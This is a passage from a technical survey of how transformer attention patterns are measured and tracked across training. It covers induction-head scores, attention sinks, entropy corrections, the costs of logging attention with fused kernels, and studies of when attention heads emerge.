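What counts as a high score depends on the probe text. On 500 different tokens repeated once, a perfect induction head would score only 0.5, because the formula includes the first copy, where there is nothing to match. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007. Mistry and colleagues found an average of 0.0007 in their untrained model and 0.0024 after 4,000 steps of training on Wikipedia articles. With training on a much larger set of web pages, the average reached 0.05 by step 10,000.

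Xu instead divides the attention on the target by a baseline for the other positions, and counts a head as an induction head if this ratio exceeds 50. If the baseline is the average weight of the other positions, a head can pass on Xu's 256-token sequences with about 16% of its attention on the target.

The **share of attention on the first token** indicates how strongly a head uses it as a sink. In a text of T tokens it is

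F = (a₂₁ + a₃₁ + … + a_T1) / (T − 1)

The sum leaves out the first row, whose only weight is always 1. When attention is spread evenly, F is 0.25 for 8 tokens but 0.006 for 1,000, so values of F are comparable only between texts of the same length. F is also easy to confuse with the share of heads that count as sinks. The earlier figure for Llama 405B is a share of attention, while those for OLMo 1B are shares of heads.

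The **maximum attention logit** is the largest raw score that a head gives to any permitted pair of positions:

M = max (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

A heatmap does not reveal M, because logits of 100, 100 and 100 give the same even pattern as logits of 0, 0 and 0. A program that records M therefore needs the queries and keys. Engineers use M and entropy mainly as warnings that a training run may be failing.

**Overlap** compares two sets of heads, such as the induction heads at one checkpoint (A) and those in the finished model (B). The usual measure is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index:

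J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of ten heads share five, the union has 15 heads and J is only 0.33, even though half of each set is in the other. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives a sense of typical values. Between the sets of components that a transformer uses for different text-editing operations, the overlap was 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs and 0.36 to 0.42 for closely related operations such as reversing and swapping.

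Overlap is different from recall, which is the fraction of the final set that is already present. Suppose an early checkpoint has 20 induction heads and the finished model has 12, with 8 in common. Recall is then 8/12, or 0.67, while overlap is 8/24, or 0.33, because 24 different heads appear in at least one of the sets. Similarly, the early checkpoints of Xu's models already contained about two-thirds of the final induction heads, although the overlap was only about a third.

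The way a program breaks ties can also inflate overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found many heads with identical scores. A fixed tie-breaking rule tended to pick the same heads each time, which made the overlap look high. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to about 0.03.

### Averages hide rare heads

Averaging a score over all of a model's heads gives a single curve for the whole model. If 2 heads out of 100 rise from 0 to 0.9 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.018. A small decline in the other 98 would cancel this out.

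Something similar happened in the video generators that Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, trained. These models start from noise and gradually turn it into a clip of 16 frames. Some of their heads attend only across time, from one frame to the others. To measure how concentrated such a head is, Ha and colleagues divide its average entropy by the maximum possible value and subtract the result from one:

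concentration = 1 − H / ln 16

Concentration is 0 when attention is spread evenly and 1 when it all goes to a single frame. The study tracked each of these heads in nine runs with models of three sizes. It selected the heads whose concentration rose by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints and whose curve passed a statistical test for a change of direction.

| Model and group of heads | Number of heads | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
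|---|---|---|---|
| **760 million parameters** | | | |
| All heads | 448 | 0.252 | 0.110 |
| Selected heads | 16 | 0.258 | 0.488 |
| Other heads | 432 | 0.252 | 0.096 |
| **1.03 billion parameters** | | | |
| All heads | 588 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Selected heads | 75 | 0.161 | 0.313 |
| Other heads | 513 | 0.186 | 0.160 |

The average makes it look as if attention simply became more diffuse in the smaller of these two models and hardly changed in the larger one. Plotting the band between the 10th and 90th percentiles would not have revealed the 16 heads either, because they make up less than 4% of all heads.

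Ha and colleagues selected these heads for their rise, so the rise itself should be interpreted cautiously. Better evidence is the size of the changes and the presence of such heads in every run, including those of the larger model, for which the selection rule was fixed in advance. The number of these heads was less stable. A second run of the larger model, with a different random seed, had 26 instead of 75, partly because many heads were close to the 0.1 threshold.

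The heatmaps show which frames each head attends to, which the concentration score leaves out. At step 1,000, one head spread its attention evenly over the 16 frames, giving each about 6%. Each frame's attention to itself then grew to 18% at step 13,000, 52% at step 26,000 and 76% at step 95,000, forming a diagonal much like the one in speech synthesis. Other heads came to attend to neighbouring frames. In one run, one of these heads attended mainly to the next frame, while the head in the same position in another run attended mainly to the previous frame.

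Ha and colleagues could not show that these heads affect video quality. Ablating ten of them had no clear effect on a measure of consistency between frames, but that measure also depends heavily on how much movement a video contains. The study needed checkpoints, and a live view limited to the average would not have shown its main result.

It also matters whether a program averages over heads before or after computing entropy. Suppose two heads each attend to a different single position. Each has an entropy of 0, so the average of their entropies is 0. Averaging their patterns first gives two weights of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. With 32 such heads, this entropy would be 3.47, even though each head is as focused as possible.

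### Entropy grows with the text

The maximum entropy for N positions is ln N, so a head that always spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 5.5 over 256 positions and 9.0 over 8,192. This dependence on length is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text and entropy may rise during the run only because the answers have become longer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, deal with this in a study of language models learning to solve mathematical problems. They compute the entropy for each token that the model writes, after averaging the patterns of all the heads in one layer. Their standard correction divides the result by ln N, where N is the number of positions that the token can attend to. As a further check, they keep only the attention to the first 256 positions, rescale those weights to add up to one,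 and compute the entropy of what remains:

H₂₅₆ = −Σ âⱼ ln âⱼ, where âⱼ = aⱼ / (a₁ + … + a₂₅₆)

A third version does the same with the k largest weights, wherever they are.

Dividing entropy by ln N can reverse a conclusion. Without this correction, the tokens with the most diffuse attention seemed to draw on more distant parts of the text, but with it, the tokens with the most concentrated attention reached slightly further back. When Li and colleagues repeated the uncorrected analysis on only the first 512 tokens of each answer, most of the difference in distance disappeared. Under every definition they tried, however, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to account for a given share of attention.

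Each correction has a weakness. A head that always splits its attention equally between two positions has an entropy of 0.69 at any length. Dividing by ln N gives 0.125 for 256 positions but 0.077 for 8,192, so the head seems to sharpen when it has not changed. The fixed-position version avoids this but ignores everything after position 256. If a head gives 99% of its attention to recent tokens, the corrected entropy describes how it distributes some or all of the remaining 1%. For a probe set, the simplest solution is to use the same texts at the same length throughout training.

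Li and colleagues also used attention entropy to change the training itself. Their program measured it during the run and gave more influence to tokens with concentrated attention early on and to tokens with diffuse attention later. In the best version, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.4 to 37.4. The entropy had to be measured during training because each update depended on the model's current attention, but no person had to look at it.

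### Choosing heads with hindsight

Researchers often avoid the problem with averages by plotting only the heads that matter in the finished model. This leaves out heads that dropped out earlier in training, and it can make a mechanism look less developed than it was.

Suppose a model has ten induction heads at step 3,000 and ten at the end, with five in common. Someone who traces the final ten back will find only five of them active at step 3,000, and might wrongly conclude that the mechanism was half built, when the model already had ten induction heads. The overlap in Xu's models was also close to half.

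The selection rule in the video study has a similar gap because it compares only the first checkpoint with the last. It would miss a head whose attention became highly concentrated and then spread out again before the end. Choosing heads at an early checkpoint and following them forwards shows the decline of those that drop out, but misses those that join later.

Even for heads that remain in use, a curve of attention scores can show when a pattern appeared but may not show when the model came to depend on it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) took the heads that had a recognisable role in three finished models and examined them at 10 to 14 checkpoints per model. At each checkpoint, it measured how much these heads attended to the position their role requires, then ablated them and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups. The attention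 score did not reliably track the effect of the ablation.

Testing every head at each checkpoint, as Xu did, avoids hindsight but produces more false hits. Mistry and colleagues counted four induction heads in their GPT-2 model before training began. Their rule selected any head for which, within ten positions either side of a token's earlier occurrence, attention peaked at the position just after that occurrence. This window has 21 positions, so chance alone would produce about seven such heads out of 144. A minimum score like Xu's excludes most of these, but it also means that a developing head counts as absent until it crosses the threshold.

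## What it costs in computation and storage

A transformer computes new attention weights at every training step. In most large runs, a live view can't simply copy these weights, because a fused kernel such as FlashAttention discards each one as soon as it has used it.

### Attention in blocks

Attention patterns take up a lot of space during training. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a common shape for models with 7 billion parameters, and a batch of 2.1 million tokens cut into sequences of 4,096, the patterns from a single training step would fill 17.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per attention weight. Writing the patterns to memory and reading them back slows training even when this is done one layer at a time. As Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains, basic attention "materializes the full attention matrix in memory", while FlashAttention-2 divides the calculation into small blocks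 that fit into the fast memory on the chip. Such a program is called "fused" because it combines several operations in one.

Softmax seems to rule this out, because it divides by the total of the whole row. A fused kernel gets round the problem by keeping two running numbers for each row: the largest logit so far, and the sum of the exponentials relative to that logit. In the four-token example, the row for "down" had logits of 1, 0, 3 and 0. In blocks of two, the calculation goes like this:

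1. The first block contains 1 and 0. The largest logit is 1, and the sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368.
2. The second block contains 3 and 0. The largest logit is now 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e¹⁻³, which gives 0.185, and adds e⁰ + e⁻³ = 1.050. The new sum is 1.235.
3. The weight of "sat" is e⁰ / 1.235 = 0.81, the same as before.

The kernel rescales its running average of the value vectors in the same way. By the end of the row, it has computed the correct output without ever storing all four weights at once.

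Training also needs the attention weights a second time, to compute gradients, and the kernel then recalculates them block by block. Engineers also use extra computation to save memory without fused kernels. NVIDIA's *core.transformer.transformer_config*, the settings documentation for the training library Megatron-Core, describes a mode that discards some intermediate results and recomputes them later. By default, it does this for the core of the attention calculation, which takes a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic.

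### What current software returns

To get the attention patterns, a developer can either rerun the model on a probe set with a slower method or change the kernel to return extra output.

PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, supports the slower method in two ways. Its standard attention function returns only the output, but its documentation, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, gives a few lines of equivalent code that store the weights in a variable, which a developer can copy to keep them. The ready-made layer, documented in *MultiheadAttention*, returns the weights when `need_weights` is true and allows the fast calculation when it is false. By default, the layer averages the weights over all its heads, so a user who wants a separate table for each head has to change a second setting.

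According to Hugging Face, the Transformers library uses PyTorch's standard attention function by default, and the option to output attention weights does not work with it. But a program can switch methods without reloading the model, so a training loop can use FlashAttention for the training batches and the basic method for the probe set. Developers can also supply their own attention function that returns the weights. If they forget to register a matching mask function, the library skips the mask without stopping the program, and the heatmaps may show tokens attending to later tokens.

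Fused kernels can return less than this, but they return more than they used to. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) documents a more flexible kernel, still a prototype, that can return the maximum logits and the logarithm of each row's total (the log-sum-exp), but not the full table. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a library of fast components for transformers, can return the maximum logit for each head. Megatron-Core can log one maximum for the whole model, and the function in NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.qk_clip*, which normally shrinks parameters when logits get too large, has a mode that only reports the maximum. Much of the demand comes from Kimi K2, a large Chinese model whose developers used the maximum logit to keep training stable.

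Support for monitoring attention during training is uneven. MaxText, Google's library for training language models, does not let a program record the maximum logit while using flash attention on GPUs.

Developers disagree about whether even this one number is practical to collect during training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, write that getting it from a production kernel takes either an invasive change to the kernel or a second calculation, and call both "unacceptable" in a large run. They monitor changes in the model's parameters instead. The company SandAI did change the kernel, and its *Support Muon QK-Clip* reports that attention ran about 1% to 2.5% slower with ordinary masks and 2% to 3.5% slower on batches of texts with different lengths, for sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. Attention is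 only part of a training step, so if it takes a tenth of the time, a 2.5% slowdown in attention adds 0.25% to the time of the run.

Given SandAI's figures, "unacceptable" seems too strong for teams whose software can already record the maximum logit. The word is fairer for a team that would have to write and test the kernel itself, and it still applies to the full attention pattern. Unlike a probe set, the maximum logit also covers the actual training batches, at every step if needed.

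### Other numbers from a fused kernel

The log-sum-exp is more useful than it looks. If L is its value for a row, then the weight of any position in that row is

weight = exp(logit − L)

For "down", L is 3.21, so the weight of "sat" is exp(3 − 3.21), or 0.81. A program that has L can therefore compute any single weight from one query and one key, without the rest of the table. Measuring the share of attention on the first token of a 4,096-token text then takes about 4,000 dot products per head instead of 8.4 million. The same method works for an induction head on a repeated random sequence, because the target position in each row is known beforehand.

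Entropy depends on the whole row, but it has a shortcut too. Substituting the formula above into the definition of entropy gives

H = L − average logit

where the average uses the attention weights. The average logit is also the dot product of the query with the average key, divided by √d. A fused kernel's job is to average value vectors under the attention weights, so if a program passes it the keys in place of the values, it returns the average key. One extra call to an unmodified kernel is then enough. For "down", the average logit is 2.54, and the entropy is 3.21 − 2.54 = 0.67 nats.

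The formula is least reliable when logits are around 100 and attention is sharp, which is when engineers most want to use it. It subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error in a 16-bit format can be larger than the result. Using the basic method on a small probe set avoids this problem.

### Storage

The amount of storage varies enormously with what a team decides to keep. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, with 2 bytes per number except for the entropy values, which take 4:

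| Stored | Size |
|---|---|
| All patterns for one text of 4,096 tokens | 34 GB |
| The same without the masked half | 17 GB |
| A checkpoint, parameters only | 14 GB |
| All queries and keys for the same text | 2.1 GB |
| All patterns for one text of 128 tokens | 34 MB |
| One entropy value per head | 4 KB |

Saving the model's attention patterns for one text of 4,096 tokens takes about 34 GB, because each of the 1,024 heads produces 4,096 × 4,096 attention weights at 2 bytes each. A checkpoint of the whole model takes less space and can reproduce the patterns for that text or any other. The gap widens quickly with length, because the space needed for the patterns grows with the square of the number of tokens while the checkpoint stays the same size. At 131,072 tokens, the patterns for one text would take 35 TB.

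Saving the queries and keys is a compromise for people who want the exact attention patterns of a few long texts without loading the model again. At 4,096 tokens, the queries and keys take a sixteenth of the space of the full attention table if the vectors have length 128, the usual size for this shape of model. For texts shorter than 256 tokens, the table takes less space than the queries and keys.

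A set of 154 checkpoints, the number Pythia has for each model, takes about 2.2 TB. Downloading it at one gigabit per second would take almost five hours. Teams training large models already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and often delete the older ones. Keeping those for later analysis mainly takes extra disk space.

Those 2.2 TB hold only the parameters. A team also needs the optimiser's state to resume the run. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With 4 bytes for each average and another 4 for a higher-precision copy of the parameter, a resumable checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB. Keeping all 154 checkpoints in this form would take 12.9 TB.

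### Computation

A probe set of 64 sequences of 512 tokens has 32,768 tokens, or 1/64 of a 2.1-million-token batch. Measuring attention requires only a forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the probe takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training. Running it once therefore takes about 1/192 of the arithmetic of a training step, or about 0.5%.

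The table below applies this to a run of 143,000 steps. The last two columns show the size of the log when the program records one entropy value per head, and when it records the full patterns for a single 128-token text.

| Probe every | Extra computation | Log of entropy values | Log of full patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| step | 0.5% | 0.6 GB | 4.8 TB |
| 100 steps | 0.005% | 6 MB | 48 GB |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0005% | 0.6 MB | 4.8 GB |

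The slower attention method raises these figures somewhat, but even if it tripled the compute needed for the probe, measuring every 100 steps would add less than 0.02% to the run's total.

Memory is the more likely problem. The full patterns for this probe set take up 34 GB, the same as for the single long text, because 64 × 512² equals 4,096². A program that collects every layer's patterns before processing any of them may run out of memory. One that reduces each layer to summary numbers before going on to the next needs only about 1 GB at a time, or 2 GB where PyTorch's basic method holds its intermediate results in 32 bits.

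Programs can also use the slow method by accident. SemanticDiff's *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA* shows a fix to the Transformers library for models with unusually long query and key vectors, such as Gemma 4. The fast kernels did not support a setting the library passed for these models, so PyTorch switched to basic attention without reporting it, built the full table of scores, and ran out of memory on long texts.

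Analysing checkpoints requires the same forward passes as measuring attention during training, but runs them later. Running the probe set on all 154 checkpoints takes about 80% (154/192) of the computation of a single training step, and the run has 143,000 steps. Analysing only the finished model requires one pass per probe set, but the reduction in computation is trivial in absolute terms.

Experiments that test what attention heads do take far more computation than measuring where they attend. Tigges and colleagues looked for the components responsible for each task at every checkpoint of several Pythia models. They used a method that scores all the connections between components in a fixed number of forward and backward passes, because testing connections by patching takes more passes as the model gets larger. Even so, they left out the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because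 of the computation required. For one task they used only 70 examples, partly so that the work would fit in GPU memory.

### Idle machines and split models

A probe can lengthen a training run by much more than the percentages above, which count only arithmetic. Suppose a run uses 256 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), and one of them runs the probe while the other 255 wait. The probe is 1/192 of a step's work, but a single accelerator does all of it, so training pauses for the length of 256/192, or 1.3, steps. Measuring at every step would more than double the length of the run. Measuring every 1,000 steps would add 0.13%, which is 256 times the figure in the table, though most teams could accept it.

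Running the probe on a spare accelerator avoids much of the delay to training. At each measurement, the run copies its parameters to the spare machine and continues training while the probe runs there. The spare adds 0.4% to the hardware of a 256-accelerator run, and each measurement adds the time to copy 14 GB. The results arrive a few steps late, which hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to stop a run.

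Larger models don't fit on one accelerator, so no single machine does the whole attention calculation. Megatron-Core can put different layers on different machines. Transformer Engine can also divide a long text, either by passing keys and values round a ring of GPUs in chunks or by giving each GPU some of the heads. In the ring arrangement, each GPU processes only part of each row of the attention pattern at a time. The overall maximum is the largest of the partial maxima, so SandAI's program finds it with one exchange between machines at the end. Assembling full patterns requires moving far more data.

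Writing and checking this code also takes time, which the percentages don't include. Many mistakes, such as averaging the heads or leaving out the mask, produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. PyTorch's standard attention function also applies whatever dropout rate it receives, even when the model is in evaluation mode, so a probe that doesn't set the rate to zero will record patterns with random gaps. A mistake like this in live monitoring can spoil the record of an entire run, while someone analysing checkpoints can correct the code and repeat the analysis.

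### Cheaper ways to keep a record

Shortening the probe texts saves the most space. A text 32 times shorter has patterns 1,024 times smaller, and 128 tokens are enough to see previous-token heads or to fit a repeated random sequence. Short texts can't show how heads behave over thousands of tokens, so a sensible probe set might combine many short texts with one or two long ones, storing only summary numbers for the long ones.

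Recording only a sample of the heads saves little besides storage, because the forward pass still has to run through the whole model. It can also miss the heads researchers are looking for. In the smaller video generator that Ha and colleagues studied, 16 of 448 heads became more focused while the rest became more diffuse. A random tenth of the heads would include fewer than two of those 16 on average, and none of them about 18% of the time. Recording one number for every head takes only 4 KB, so a program might as well do that and save full patterns for only a few heads.

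Summary numbers take little enough computation and storage to record every 100 steps. Extra checkpoints take more storage, so they belong where attention changes quickly. In a run with Pythia's schedule, saving every 100 steps from step 600 to step 5,000 would add 40 checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 560 GB, or about a quarter more storage, and it would catch the 700-step pattern that the published schedule could miss. Saving every 100 steps for the whole run would take 20 TB.

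The remaining option is to save few checkpoints and repeat a stretch of training when something in it turns out to be interesting. Repeating 1,000 steps takes 0.7% of the run's computation. Probing every 100 steps for the entire run takes about as much arithmetic as 7 training steps, so the repeat takes more than a hundred times as much computation as recording those numbers during the original run. The repeat also needs a nearby checkpoint from which training can resume. Keeping one every 10,000 steps takes 1.2 TB, but the event may then fall almost 10,000 steps after the last checkpoint before it, and reaching it would take up to 7% of the run's computation.

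FlashAttention adds to the risk that the repeat drifts away from the original. NVIDIA warns that FlashAttention's fastest mode is non-deterministic, so the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. A slower deterministic mode avoids this, but only if the team also used it in the original run. Results can also differ between kernels, according to PyTorch's documentation, so a repeat on newer hardware may diverge if the library chooses another kernel, even if everything else is the same. Repeating a stretch of training is a reasonable way to study a change that happens in every run, but studying a one-off event, such as a brief pattern that depended on small rounding differences, requires a record from the original run.

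## When attention patterns form, and what forms with them

The most basic advantage of checkpoints over a finished model is that researchers can use them to find out when an attention pattern appeared and what else changed in the model at about the same time.

### The induction bump

In the best-known study of this timing, published in 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through the training of a range of language models, using only saved checkpoints. The heads formed in a short window early in training. During that window, the loss curve had a visible bump and the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. Barez and colleagues describe a model before the window as predicting from token frequencies, with no improvement when the same sequence had already appeared in the text.

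Later work makes the date look less like a constant. Even the accounts of the original window differ: Barez and colleagues put it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, put it at 1 to 3 billion. They trained their own small GPT-2 models with many combinations of batch size (texts per step) and context size (tokens per text), and saved 30 checkpoints of each. At every checkpoint they measured how much the best head attended to the right position in a repeated random sequence. They dated the heads to the point where this score began its steep rise. The number of steps before that point follows a simple formula:

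U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, C is the context size, and T is about 574,000. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Multiplying U by the B × C tokens in each step gives the date in tokens:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When batches are four times larger, the heads appear after 40% fewer steps but 2.4 times as many tokens. Runs with different settings are therefore hard to compare by either steps or tokens.

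For Pythia, with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens in each batch, the formula puts the start of the rise at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Xu dates the induction heads of Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens because the main series of sampled checkpoints goes from step 512, where no head had passed the threshold of 50, to step 3,000, where several had. But Xu also checked the noise in the measurement at a few other checkpoints, including step 1,000, where the strongest head already had a ratio of 125 after 2.1 billion tokens.

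Induction heads also require repetition in the training text. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never produced them, and more repeated word pairs made their rise steeper but not earlier. In artificial data, the heads never formed if a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, however often tokens recurred.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to the induction heads and found those samples spread evenly over the whole run, although the heads appeared suddenly. The researchers then replaced influential samples in a 100-step stretch of the window with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Influential samples from either period worked better than random ones. The heads kept developing even without 95% of the samples in that stretch. Someone reading the current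 batch during the run would probably have found nothing to explain the heads' sudden appearance.

Forming the heads early gives a temporary advantage. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) studied models that had a short round of training on ordinary text before the main training. After 10 million words of main training, their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 45% lower than that of models starting from random parameters. After 300 million words, it was only 1% lower. Transplanting a single induction circuit into a model with random parameters gave about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words.

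### The first hundred steps

Before this window, the loss falls steeply while attention hardly changes. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) showed this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* for Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, using 19 checkpoints of each. For every head, they averaged the attention from one token type to another over 2 million tokens of text. The result is a fixed table with an entry for, say, "was" attending to "October".

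They then replaced each head's output with a prediction from the table, based on which tokens were present but not their order. If the loss stays the same, the head's response to that particular text added nothing beyond its average behaviour. They did this for the 1,000 most common token types, which cover 65% of positions.

Up to about step 100, the replacement made almost no difference, although the loss fell by more than three nats over the same steps. The tables barely changed until step 128. In this period, the models learned through changes to the embeddings (the initial token vectors), the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. A head's attention to different token types initially varied by a factor of about 1.5, as expected from random parameters. By the end of training, it varied by a factor of more than 20.

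After step 128, the replacement began to raise the loss, and the tables changed quickly up to and during the window in which induction heads form. The tables then stabilised, but the replacement raised the loss by increasing amounts as the models came to rely more on the specific text.

A live display of heatmaps would therefore have shown very little in the first hundred steps, and a viewer might have thought the model was not learning. The tables give averages, so the pattern on a single text could have changed more than the averages did. But the replacement test limits how much such changes could have affected the loss.

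The turning point came at the same step in all three models, which Adler and colleagues take as a sign that it depends on the data seen and not on model size. But all Pythia models train on the same data in the same order, and their learning rate climbs over the first 1,430 steps. At step 128 it was still at about 9% of its peak, so the shared timing may partly reflect the shared schedule.

### Ten seeds, ten dates

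For more specific abilities, the date varies a great deal between runs. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. They used one prompt for each of four tasks:

- copying a string of numbers a second time
- completing a word that has already appeared in the text, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
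- naming the person who receives something, in a sentence about two people

A model counted as having the ability if the right token was its top prediction at the final checkpoint. The binary search described earlier then found the first checkpoint with that ability, assuming that the model kept it from then on.

All twenty models with 160 or 410 million parameters succeeded at the copying task, but some of the smaller models never did. The point in training at which models succeeded varied widely between seeds of the same size, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within one run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints at this stage of training are usually 1,000 steps apart, so the jump happened within about 2 billion tokens.

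Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size, but they dated the first rise in an attention score. Baherwani and colleagues, who found an advantage for larger models, dated the point at which one token overtook all others on one prompt. The two findings could both be right if larger models need less time to turn a developing pattern into a correct answer. Even small models learned early to complete the repeated word, the task closest to pure induction.

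Readable attention patterns appeared together with the abilities. On the copying task, one head changed from nearly even attention to attending to the previous token, and another began attending to the matching place in the first copy. On the sentence about two people, one head's attention from the last position had gone in large part to "John", and after the jump most of it went to the right answer, "Mary".

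To test whether the patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues used patching:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that solved it and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before, which failed, and made one head use its later pattern. All the parameters, including those that produce the value vectors, stayed as they were.
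3. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 whose later patterns most increased the probability of the right token.
4. They patched several of these heads together, up to all 16.

Patching the group of heads recovered most of the jump, and patching more heads gave a larger gain. The earlier model could evidently already use the right information, but its heads did not yet move it to the right position.

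One reason for caution is that the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to show the effect. Choosing heads on some prompts and patching them on others would be a harder test. When they compared the heads chosen for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, they found that the prompts shared some heads, though usually a minority. The overlap averaged 0.23, compared with 0.05 expected by chance, but ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 depending on the seed.

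They also excluded heads whose attention to the first token increased at every position, because many of the top-ranked heads were turning into attention sinks. This makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret. But if patching the excluded heads also helped, part of the improvement may have come from heads learning to add less.

This experiment needs one checkpoint from before the jump and one from after it, so it could not have been done with the final model alone. A live view might have narrowed the gap between the checkpoints, but it would have added nothing else.

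### Parity on sixteen bits

Baherwani and colleagues also used an artificial task for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. Each sequence has 16 random input bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Output 5, for example, might depend on inputs 2, 7 and 11. The three inputs for each output stay the same throughout the run. A transformer with one layer and eight heads has to find the right three for each output from 560 possible sets.

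The total loss had long plateaus with sudden drops between them. The researchers plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that each drop occurred when the model learned one particular bit. In the case they examined most closely, the loss on one bit fell to zero between steps 2,500 and 3,000, and the entropy of two of the eight heads fell at the same time. Both heads had spread their attention roughly evenly before the drop, and afterwards they jointly covered the right inputs for that bit. Other seeds learned the bits in a different order and at different times.

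The researchers averaged the attention patterns over a batch before calculating entropy. This works here because the correct positions to attend to are the same for every input, but it would make an induction head on ordinary text look diffuse.

The researchers added a constant to the logits of the right positions to check that finding those positions was the slow part. The model then learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With eight relevant inputs for each output instead of three, there are 12,870 possible sets, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With the added constant, it learned in fewer than 1,000. When the input had 32 bits, the model could usually learn only the simplest patterns, in which an output depends on one input or on all of them.

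A second task used simple rules that update each cell of a row from its neighbours. The plateau grew longer as the rows did, but when the researchers boosted the right logits, it lasted only about 100 steps at any row length. More heads also lowered the final loss on both tasks, perhaps because each head has a separate chance of finding a useful pattern. But the right positions are fixed in these tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues note that heads that match content, such as induction heads, may behave differently.

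### One pattern after another

When a task needs several attention patterns, models may learn them in a regular order. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four. The first group has the most influence and the third the least. The study followed a transformer with three heads:

| Training time | Attention |
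|---|---|
| 0 | Even in all three heads |
| 60 | All three heads on the first group |
| 300 | Two heads on the first group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One head on each group |

The model's predictions went through the same stages. The researchers trained other models that had access to only the last four or eight tokens. The full model first came close to the four-token model, then to the eight-token one, and finally went beyond both. The full model therefore learned to use each group of tokens at about the same time as it learned to attend to that group.

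The order depended on the differences in importance. When three groups were equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together. When the attention parameters of all the heads started out identical, a simplified version of the model never got past the first pattern, because nothing made the heads diverge.

Patterns can also form in order because one depends on another. The 24-layer transformer in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* had to follow chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" to find the value of c. It made little progress for about 450 of its 800 epochs, and then an induction mechanism appeared in layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon reused it for the next link, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later did the same for the remaining links. In related experiments, models could learn the task when they had to give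 every link in the chain, but failed at every depth tested when they had to give only the last one, even on chains of three links.

A finished model contains all of these patterns at once. In the 24-layer example, the heads' positions are at least weak evidence of the order in which they formed, because each new link used a higher layer. Position can't show the order for three heads in the same layer.

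Some abrupt changes also happen late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch a specific piece of information from earlier in a text, at 45 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2. The number stayed around 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. This was a single run, so the timing of the rise may depend on its data or learning rate.

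### Attention sinks grow slowly

Attention sinks are easy to find in a finished model, and comparing finished models can reveal some of their causes. Barbero and colleagues found that if a model always had a special opening marker in training, removing the marker afterwards removed the sink. A model trained without the marker still formed a slightly weaker sink at the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with a function whose weights do not have to sum to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters, presumably because a head no longer had to assign attention when no token was relevant to it.

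Checkpoints also show how attention sinks, the heads that attend mainly to the first token, spread during training. Xu found that sinks made up 11% of heads in Pythia 1B after 6 billion tokens, 46% after 80 billion and 58% at the end. In OLMoE, the share rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 76% after 5.1 trillion. Sinks first became common in the middle layers, and the two lowest layers had none at any checkpoint. Heads that became sinks stayed sinks, whereas some induction heads later lost their role.

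Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, measured in tokens. That figure compares when the first three induction heads form with when half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, the first sinks were already present at the checkpoint where the first induction heads appeared. There is clear evidence that sinks take much longer to spread, but less evidence about which starts first.

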